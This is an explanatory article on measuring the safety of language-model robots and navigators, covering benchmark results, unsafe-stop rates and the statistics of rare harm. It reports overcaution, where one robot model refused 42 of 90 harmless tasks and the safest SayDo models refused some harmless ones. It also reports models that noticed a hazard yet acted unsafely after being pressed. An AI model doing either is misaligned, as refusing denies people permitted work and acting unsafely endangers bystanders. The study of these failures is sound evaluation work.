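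Knowing the dangers also reduces unnecessary refusals. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* tested a robot arm on tasks it should refuse, tasks it could do safely with care, and harmless versions to catch overcaution. A model that received only the written task correctly refused all 96 dangerous tasks, but it also refused 42 of 90 harmless ones. When it was also given an image of the scene and a fixed set of safety functions to choose from, it still refused all 96 dangerous tasks but none of the harmless ones, which neither the image nor the functions achieved alone.

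On a physical arm, the full system moved a coffee cup past a laptop in all five trials without carrying it over the keyboard, whereas ordinary obstacle avoidance did so in only one. When moving raw steak, the full system completed four of five trials, all four safely. Obstacle avoidance alone completed all five, but only one safely. One failed trial is far too little evidence to estimate how much safer behaviour lowers the success rate.

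### What remains when the robot knows the hazards

An evaluator can estimate how much of the drop in success is unavoidable by repeating a test with the hazards marked for the robot. GPT-4o's success fell by 27.5 points when it had to find the hazards itself and by 5 points when it was given them. Most of the drop came from not knowing what to guard against, so better perception could in principle remove that part. The remaining 5 points are closer to the loss caused by the precautions themselves.

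On a street, safer behaviour will always make some deliveries late or prevent them. A safe route can be longer, a signal can take two minutes to change, and a flooded underpass may have no way round. In such cases the operator has to choose between a late or failed delivery and a more dangerous one. Other losses arise only from the scoring, because SPL compares the robot's path with a route through traffic or because the robot no longer completes tasks unsafely. A better score would remove those losses. Safer behaviour increases success when the danger itself would stop the robot from arriving, as it did for the robots that got stuck against walls.

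Whether preventing an unsafe stop lowers task completion depends on how close the stop is to the goal. A robot that stops in a junction far from its goal has already failed, so halting at the kerb instead would not lower task completion. In the kerb example, 15 of the 20 low-confidence runs would have failed anyway, so preventing the first eight unsafe stops lost few successes. But if the robot would have stopped in the road close enough to the goal to count as an arrival, halting at the kerb before it comes within the tolerance loses a success under the standard score.

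## Whether better navigators are safer

If the robots that navigate best also stopped most safely, an evaluator could rank robots for safety by task completion (TC), without using a hazard map. Whether better navigators stop more safely depends on how dangerous their remaining failures are and how safe their successes are.

### Fewer failures, fewer odd places to stop

The exposure argument for arrival scores is that a robot that rarely gets lost has fewer chances to end up somewhere dangerous. A robot that recognises its goal is also less likely to stop beside a lookalike. Better vision can reduce more than one kind of error. FireNav, for example, reduced both collisions and false STOPs.

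The argument can be put in one formula. If s is the share of completed runs that end in a hazard zone, and f is the share of failed runs that do, then:

unsafe-stop rate = TC · s + (1 − TC) · f

Suppose s is 5% and f is 30%. Raising TC from 60% to 90% halves the unsafe-stop rate, from 15% to 7.5%. But better navigation alone can't bring the rate below 5%, because even a robot that always arrives will stop dangerously in 5% of its runs. The gain also shrinks if the remaining failures are the most dangerous ones. If f doubles to 60% because the robot now fails mostly at complicated junctions, the rate falls only to 10.5%.

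The best evidence that ability brings safety comes from robot arms. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, built 66 simulated tabletop scenarios around hazards such as hot cookware, fragile objects and table edges. A run counts as unsafe if the arm breaks a hard limit, for instance by pressing too hard or coming too close to a heated area. Their published outcomes for four systems give these figures:

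| | Tasks completed | Unsafe share of successes | Unsafe share of failures | All unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 48% | 12.5% | 28.8% | 21% |
| RDT | 40% | 25.0% | 43.3% | 36% |
| DP | 34% | 29.4% | 48.5% | 42% |
| ACT | 32% | 37.5% | 54.4% | 49% |

The systems rank in the same order in every column. More of the weaker systems' failures were dangerous, so doing less did not make them safer.

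By the same formula, if ACT had completed 48% of its tasks but kept its own values of s and f, its unsafe rate would have been 46% instead of 49%. Completing more tasks therefore explains only about 3 points of the 28-point difference between ACT and OpenVLA-oft. The rest comes from OpenVLA-oft being unsafe less often, both when it completed a task and when it failed.

Precise control probably explains much of this, because an arm that can place a pot accurately can also keep it away from a hot surface. The same should hold for a street robot that has to stay clear of the kerb. But precise control isn't enough for choosing a safe place to stop, since a robot can make a well-controlled stop in the middle of a junction.

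### One wrong decision among many

The opposing argument is that a robot can know the way without knowing where it is dangerous to stand. For example, an instruction to stop by the bakery helps a robot find the bakery but includes no warning that a tram runs past the door. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a similar gap in drone control, where models that write good code often do poorly on safety.

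Key point accuracy (KPA) is especially easy to misread as a sign of safety, because it gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two robots each get nine of ten key decisions right, for a KPA of 90%. The first sets off in the wrong direction, corrects itself and reaches the goal. The second makes no mistake until the end, when it stops one node early, inside the last junction. If the second robot did this on every route, its unsafe-stop rate would be 100%. Its task completion (TC) would also be 100%, because a stop next to the goal counts as completion.

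More generally, let e be the chance of a mistake at each key point, h the share of mistakes that are dangerous, and k the number of key points. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous mistake in a run is:

P = 1 − (1 − e · h)^k

With six key points, a 5% error rate and 30% of errors dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous error is 8.7%. Cutting the error rate to 2% raises KPA from 95% to 98% and, if the mix of errors stays the same, lowers that chance to 3.5%. If 75% of the remaining errors are dangerous, the chance is still 8.7%.

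Some dangers don't involve a wrong turn. Where the route goes straight on, KPA scores "forward" as correct even if the signal is red.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between single decisions and whole tasks. It tested nine language models on household chores described entirely in text, with an average of 12 potential hazards per scene. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate at judging whether a single action was safe, at 92.6%, but it completed fewer than 65% of the longer tasks safely. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the longer tasks, completing 78% of them safely. If a model had a 98% chance of avoiding each of 12 hazards, it would avoid all of them about 78% of the time (0.98¹²). This calculation is only illustrative, since some runs failed for other reasons.

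### Six indoor navigators

The most direct evidence on navigation comes from the six systems that Pham and colleagues tested on the same indoor routes, here with the simulator letting robots slide along walls:

| | Success rate | Actions that hit an obstacle | Successes with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 4.9% | 56.8% |
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 4.0% | 41.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 4.9% | 40.2% |
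| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 6.8% | 38.5% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 8.0% | 40.9% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 6.1% | 41.5% |

The evidence is mixed. The three most successful systems hit obstacles in fewer than 5% of their actions, compared with 6% to 8% for the other three. But the better navigators' successful runs were no less likely to include contact. ETPNav succeeded more than twice as often as Seq2Seq, a baseline from 2020, yet about 40% of each system's successful runs included contact.

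With sliding switched off, the link between higher success and less contact looks much stronger. ETP-R1 succeeded in 50.5% of runs and hit something in 13.9% of its actions, while CMA succeeded in 12.1% and hit something in 62.4%. This evidence is weaker than it seems because robots that get stuck against walls fail, which means the success rate in this setting partly measures collisions.

The same system's contact rate can also change while its success rate stays the same, so success rates alone would not reveal the change. On a second dataset with longer routes, ETP-R1 succeeded in 64.4% of runs, almost the same as on the first, but 79.1% of its successes included contact, up from 41.7%. The robot's body and camera also differed, so the longer routes may not fully explain the increase.

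### Eight recent models on a crowded street

The tests by Xu and colleagues in their simulated city used newer, general-purpose models. Across all three levels of crowding, the results were:

| | Reached the destination | Collisions per run | Vehicle collisions in 108 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 25.6 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.2% | 22.4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.3% | 20.9 | 4 |
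| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.4% | 27.7 | 6 |
| Inkling | 94.4% | 21.9 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 92.6% | 59.5 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91.7% | 51.4 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 19.6 | 10 |

Of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5 reached its destination least often and had the fewest collisions overall, but it had the most collisions with vehicles. Its safety ranking therefore depends on whether one counts all collisions or only those with vehicles.

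Differences in success rate explain only about 20% of the variation in average collisions between these models, while the time the robots spent waiting for answers explains far more. Models with higher success rates did hit fewer vehicles, without exception, but largely because hitting a vehicle ends the run, and 46 of the 48 failed runs involved a vehicle collision. The robots were guided to each stage of the route and rarely got lost, so the success rate mainly measured whether they got through traffic without being hit. It is therefore weak evidence of whether skill at following directions makes a robot safer.

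A comparison between two trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B is more useful because both had the same three-second delay before each action. The first learned to copy the actions of an expert route planner. The second used reinforcement learning on recorded runs, including some by an earlier version of itself. Both reached the destination in 87.5% of 32 runs, and their SPL was almost identical (0.865 and 0.870). Despite these similar scores, the first had 6.7 collisions per 100 m of progress and the second had 2.0. They hit vehicles equally often, so the difference came from collisions with people and objects.

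### Plans with hidden dangers

The largest study of the question, *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), tests planning without movement or vision. It introduced DESPITE, a set of 12,279 planning tasks written in a formal language. The model receives a list of objects, facts and permitted actions, and has to write a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife, and one of the facts is that a child is near the table. The robot can achieve the goal by leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer, but only the drawer is safe.

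The model can see the fact about the child but not the rule that makes the table dangerous. A program that checks the plan keeps a danger value d, which starts at zero. Some actions have a danger condition, and the program tests it just before each such action:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δ if the condition holds, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Here δ is how much danger the action adds. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and d is still zero at the end. A STOP action would fit this scheme well, since stopping is harmless on a pavement but dangerous on a crossing.

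Zhang and colleagues calculate four scores from these checks:

- feasibility (F) is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal
- safety (S) is the share for which it reaches the goal without triggering a danger
- safety precision is S / F, the share of working plans that are safe
- safety intention (SI) is the share of all plans that trigger no danger, whether or not they work

Safety precision is one minus the unsafe share of successes in the four-outcome table. To measure SI, the program allows impossible actions and checks only the danger value, so a model still gets credit for putting a knife in a drawer even if it omits the step of opening the drawer first.

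The researchers ran 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Among the 18 open models, feasibility ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety intention stayed between 38% and 57%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 26.8 points in feasibility but only 4.5 points in safety intention. Three proprietary reasoning models scored 71% to 81% on safety intention. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also proprietary, scored 50%, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57%, so neither being proprietary nor reasoning was enough on its own to produce a high score.

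| | Feasible | Feasible and safe | Feasible but dangerous | Safety intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 30.9% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 99.5% | 81.0% | 18.5% | 81.4% |

Both safe and dangerous plans become more common from the first row to the third. A planner that becomes more capable but not much more aware of danger can do more harm, because more of its dangerous plans work. GPT-5 is an exception because of its higher safety intention, since its feasibility is almost the same as DeepSeek's.

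Zhang and colleagues found that one score is roughly the product of two others:

S ≈ F × SI

For DeepSeek, 0.993 × 0.569 gives 56.5%, close to the actual value of 56.3%. Across all 23 models, a straight line relating S to this product explains 99% of the variation in S. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger open models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work.

The 99% fit is less impressive than it looks. S equals F times safety precision by definition, so S is close to F times SI whenever safety precision is close to SI. For a model whose plans nearly all work, those two scores are almost the same. In the middle of the range, F times SI can be far from S. For Qwen3-Coder-480B the product is 25%, but only 16.8% of the model's plans were feasible and safe. Its working plans were dangerous more often than its plans in general, perhaps because the safe plan typically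 needs one more action, which gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

Other results support the separation between planning and safety more directly. Long plans made tasks much harder to solve but only slightly harder to keep safe. Tasks that needed extra steps for safety showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers added irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini's feasibility stayed almost perfect, but its safety score fell by 22.9 points. The last result is worrying for navigation because streets are full of irrelevant detail.

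The percentages don't apply directly to robots on a street. The researchers chose the 1,044 tasks because a panel of models had struggled with them, and they tested the models in November 2025. A street robot would also have to detect the child or the tram rails before it could reason about them.

### Better at maps, worse in a fire

In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave older models short diagnostic questions, repeating each one 100 times. In one, the model had to draw a route across a grid of text characters, with some cells marked as unknown. GPT-5 succeeded in 93% of attempts. In 27% of attempts, it assumed that unknown cells were blocked and correctly answered that no path existed. An ordinary arrival score would count this cautious answer as a failure. The failed attempts included diagonal moves, which the rules prohibited and which could take a real robot across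 the corner of an obstacle.

Another question described a building on fire and asked which of four directions to take. A harder version mentioned that important thesis materials were in the lab. The results of three of the hard tests are worth comparing:

| | Route on a fully visible map | Tracking turns from text | Fire evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 100% | 67% |
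| GPT-4o | 0% | 53% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was far better than its predecessor at the two spatial tasks but worse at directing a person out of a burning building. In 32% of its answers it sent the person to collect documents, and in 1% it sent them to a server room that wasn't in the description. GPT-5 was best or joint best at every task, so the results don't suggest that spatial ability makes a model less safe.

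The results show that navigation ability and safety can move in opposite directions between model versions, but the evidence is very limited. Repeating one question a hundred times measures how consistently a model answers that question. The models' ranking might change with a different building or distraction. The test also lists the safe direction as one of four choices, whereas a robot on a street has to recognise without prompting that there is a choice to make.

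### Noticing the hazard and going ahead

Tests of late-2026 models suggest that even awareness of danger isn't enough to make a model act safely. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which following an ordinary instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. In one, the robot has to clear away a knife, and the only free space is in a child's toy box. Each task came in six forms, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to direct control of a simulated arm. If a model refused, a simulated operator pressed it up to three times to continue.

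| | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe when controlling the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |
| All six models | 14% | 47% |

The three proprietary models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every form of the test, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%. This is some evidence that stronger models are safer. But the safest models also showed signs of refusing harmless tasks, and a test of six models can't separate the effect of general ability from that of safety training.

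In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model had identified the hazard before it acted. The share was 55% when the model worked step by step, though the program that checked its output for mentions of the hazard also had less text to search. Better hazard recognition alone would therefore not have prevented many of these failures.

The hazardous tasks had no safe solution, as in the household tests by Chang and colleagues, whereas a robot about to stop on a crossing can usually go on to the far pavement. None of the eleven tasks involves finding a route, so they do not measure how often these models would go on. Alt's results do give an evaluator a reason to score the robot's position instead of its commentary, because a robot that says it is standing on a tram line may still issue STOP there.

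## How many runs it takes to show that unsafe stops are rare

A test large enough to measure a robot's success rate can be far too small to measure its unsafe-stop rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, recommends at least 100 runs per task for firm conclusions about that task. For a robot that succeeds nine times in ten, 100 runs give a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough for many purposes.

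The same 100 runs give much less information about rare harm. If one of them ends in an unsafe stop, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.03% to 5.4%, or from about one unsafe stop in 4,000 runs to one in 18.

The evaluator may also see no unsafe stop at all. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

More than a third of such tests would therefore give the robot a perfect record.

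### What a clean record proves

If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no unsafe stop in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n independent runs has an unsafe stop, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe stops is about 3/n. After 300 such runs, an evaluator can conclude only that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a company making 50 deliveries a day would have an unsafe stop every other day on average. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without an unsafe stop. A single unsafe stop raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 470 runs, instead of 300, to show a rate below 1%.

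For small tests, the exact formula is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the failure rate of a robot with no observed failures as potentially as high as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. Some papers report a slightly higher bound because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Han and colleagues did this for GPT-5, which answered their hard fire-evacuation question correctly all 100 times, and got an upper bound of 3.62% on its failure rate.

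### Telling two systems apart

To compare two systems with unsafe-stop rates p₁ and p₂, an evaluator needs roughly this many runs of each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its "power") at the usual 5% two-sided significance level. Telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per system. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 per system.

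By comparison, *Physical AI* gives 356 trials per system as the number needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. Detecting that one robot is twice as dangerous as another therefore takes about three times as many runs as detecting a ten-point improvement in success.

Most published navigation tests have far fewer runs than that. None of the tests in the table below measured unsafe stops, so the last column shows what each test would have proved about their rate if it had found none, assuming every run was independent.

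| Test | Runs per system | Upper 95% bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, physical robot | 35 | 8.2% |
| IndustryNav, warehouses | 96 | 3.1% |
| Zhou and colleagues, indoor routes | 100 | 3.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, city streets | 108 | 2.7% |
| Pham and colleagues, RxR-CE | 1,223 | 0.24% |
| Pham and colleagues, R2R-CE | 1,839 | 0.16% |

Only the last two have enough runs to tell 2% from 4%, and both are indoors.

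Running both systems on the same routes can reduce the number of runs needed. Pham and colleagues compared success rates when sliding was on and when it was off using McNemar's test, which uses only the routes where the two results differ. If the more dangerous robot stopped unsafely on every route where the safer one did, about 390 shared routes would be enough to distinguish an unsafe-stop rate of 2% from one of 4%. If the two robots' unsafe stops were unrelated, the evaluator would still need about 1,140.

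A sequential test can also reduce the number of runs needed. The evaluator checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary test would produce too many false findings. According to *Physical AI*, one sequential method needs up to 32% fewer trials. Sequential testing lets the evaluator reject a dangerous robot quickly, since one with a 10% unsafe-stop rate will have its first unsafe stop after about ten runs on average. But it can't reduce the 300 clean runs needed to show a rate below 1%.

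*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines sequential testing with measures that carry more information than pass or fail. Batra and colleagues explained in 2020 why pass-or-fail scores are so noisy. A robot that takes almost the same path every time can get very different SPL scores because it sometimes stops just inside the tolerance and sometimes just outside. An unsafe-stop rate is noisy for the same reason when a robot stops close to the kerb. Recording the robot's distance from the traffic lane would show how narrow the margin is, even if every stop happened to be safe.

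Simulation makes it practical to do many runs, but the simulator may be wrong. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to draw valid conclusions about real performance from a few physical runs and many simulated ones. This is harder when the harm is rare. Fifty physical runs without an unsafe stop are compatible with any rate up to 5.8%, so they can hardly show whether the simulator is missing unsafe stops.

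### Runs in the same place

Two routes that end at the same junction are not independent tests, because whatever made the robot stop in the road once will probably do so again. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, makes a similar point that tests of grasping unfamiliar objects should be judged by the number of objects tried rather than the number of attempts. Tests for unsafe stops should likewise be judged by the number of different places they include.

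A standard formula converts clustered runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here m is the number of runs in each scene, and ρ is the correlation between the results of runs in the same scene. If ρ is 0.1, 300 clean runs, with 30 in each of ten scenes, are equivalent to about 77 independent runs, and the upper bound is 3.9% instead of 1%. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to ten independent runs, and the bound is 26%.

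An evaluator cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because every run has the same result. The evaluator has to assume a value or show how the bound changes with the unit counted as independent. Xu and colleagues ran each model 108 times, on 36 routes across five maps, at three levels of crowding. A clean record would give an upper bound of 2.7% if every run counted separately, 8.0% if only routes did, and 45% if only maps did. The 2.7% figure is too optimistic, because each busier level keeps the pedestrians of the quieter one and adds more, but 45% is too pessimistic, since one map contains many different crossings.

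Larger test sets have the same weakness. The whole Room-to-Room dataset covers 90 buildings, so the 1,839 R2R-CE runs must average at least 20 per building. Pham and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their collision guard by resampling individual runs, which treats routes in the same building as independent. Resampling whole buildings would probably give wider intervals. They did remove one kind of dependence from RxR-CE by keeping a single run for each combination of path and language group.

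Repeating a route adds even less variety. Dai and colleagues made 300 runs with GPT-6-Astra, but on only 100 routes.

Physical tests also make runs depend on each other in other ways, such as through a shared operator or a robot that works without a break. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory, each job starts with the equipment as the previous job left it. The paper therefore recommends treating each sequence of jobs as one observation or correcting for the dependence, but warns that such corrections can be unreliable when there are few sequences.

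### Test sets packed with hazards

An evaluator can collect more unsafe stops from the same number of runs by choosing dangerous routes. The raw rate then overstates the danger on ordinary streets, but the evaluator can reweight it:

street rate = Σ wₖ · pₖ

where pₖ is the unsafe-stop rate on routes of type k, and wₖ is the share of real deliveries that use such routes. Suppose two robots each make 200 runs on each of three types of route:

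| What is near the goal | Unsafe stops, robot A | Unsafe stops, robot B | Share of real deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level crossing | 20 | 10 | 1% |
| Busy junction | 12 | 10 | 9% |
| Neither | 2 | 4 | 90% |
| **Rate in the test** | 5.7% | 4.0% | |
| **Reweighted rate** | 1.5% | 2.3% | |

B is safer in the test, but A would probably stop unsafely less often in service, because most deliveries go to ordinary places. This is uncertain because A's lead depends on two unsafe stops against B's four. A test set made up mostly of hazardous routes provides the least evidence about ordinary routes, which contribute most to the rate in service. An operator might still prefer B because it stops on level crossings half as often.

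The evaluator needs a source for the weights, such as a company's delivery records, and the weights will differ between districts. If the evaluator compares the robots with random stopping, that baseline needs the same weights. Neither reweighting nor extra runs will correct wrong hazard labels.

A benchmark can still be useful without estimating the street rate. If dangerous routes raise the two systems' rates from 2% and 4% to 20% and 40%, about 80 runs per system are enough to tell them apart, instead of 1,140. Developers can also learn from a single unsafe stop, however rare the situation, by replaying the run and looking for the cause. Xu and colleagues used deliberately crowded streets to show that slow answers put robots in danger, though their results can't show how many collisions an average delivery would involve. A rate measured on such streets doesn't apply to a normal pavement,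 and the systems may rank differently there.

### Per run, per kilometre or per hazard

Even with enough data, the ranking can depend on what the evaluator divides by. Here are three hypothetical delivery services after 1,000 runs each:

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe stops | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Distance travelled | 200 km | 600 km | 500 km |
| Hazard zones encountered | 1,000 | 1,200 | 4,000 |
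| Unsafe stops per 100 runs | **1.0** | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe stops per 100 km | 5.0 | **2.5** | 4.0 |
| Unsafe stops per 100 hazards | 1.0 | 1.25 | **0.5** |

Each service is the safest by one measure. A makes short trips in a quiet district, B makes long ones, and C works among busy junctions. A customer or a city can use the rate per run to see how often a delivery ends badly. The rate per hazard better reflects the robot's judgement, because it allows for C's harder streets.

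The rates per kilometre and per hazard can both make a bad navigator look safer than it is. A lost robot that wanders round a park covers more distance, which lowers its rate per kilometre, and a robot that passes the same junction four times lowers its rate per hazard. The rate per run avoids these problems if all systems attempt the same routes, but it can still make a robot that gets stuck early look safer than it is, as the collision counts by Xu and colleagues showed.

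The numerator needs the same care. The robotaxi company Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If an analyst used the rate of one crash in 200 miles as the benchmark, a robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as those drivers.

### Measuring in service

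Waymo's record shows how much exposure it takes to measure rare harm directly. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than comparable human drivers.

The 95% figure is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are enough for this comparison because the difference is so large. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone. By the rule of three, showing that an event happens less than once in 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without that event.

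Waymo also reweights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Time of day matters too. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people drive 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but crash two to six times as often per mile then as they do on average. Waymo's fleet does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight, so comparing its crash rate with the all-day human average would be unfair to Waymo.

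Service data take so long to collect that the system changes in the meantime. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant updates make it hard to draw firm conclusions, because today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the data by version would weaken the statistics. Companies that run language-model robots must also choose whether to pool or split their data each time they replace the model, since 300 runs without an unsafe stop on the old model prove little about the new one.

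Crash data also leave out most unsafe stops. Waymo counts a stop in the road only if it leads to a crash, and to match police records, it excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. The comparison would therefore not include a crash in which a driver swerved around a stalled robotaxi and hit a cyclist, or a stop that blocked an ambulance for 20 minutes.

Regulators can judge such events very differently. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. They hit nothing and nobody was hurt, but six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, but even if it included freeways, it would have recorded no crash from this incident.

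A delivery company could count unsafe stops during real deliveries. It would not need millions of miles, because unsafe stops are likely to be much more common than serious crashes. At 50 deliveries a day, it would reach 1,140 runs in about 23 days, but pedestrians and drivers would be exposed to the robots' mistakes throughout.
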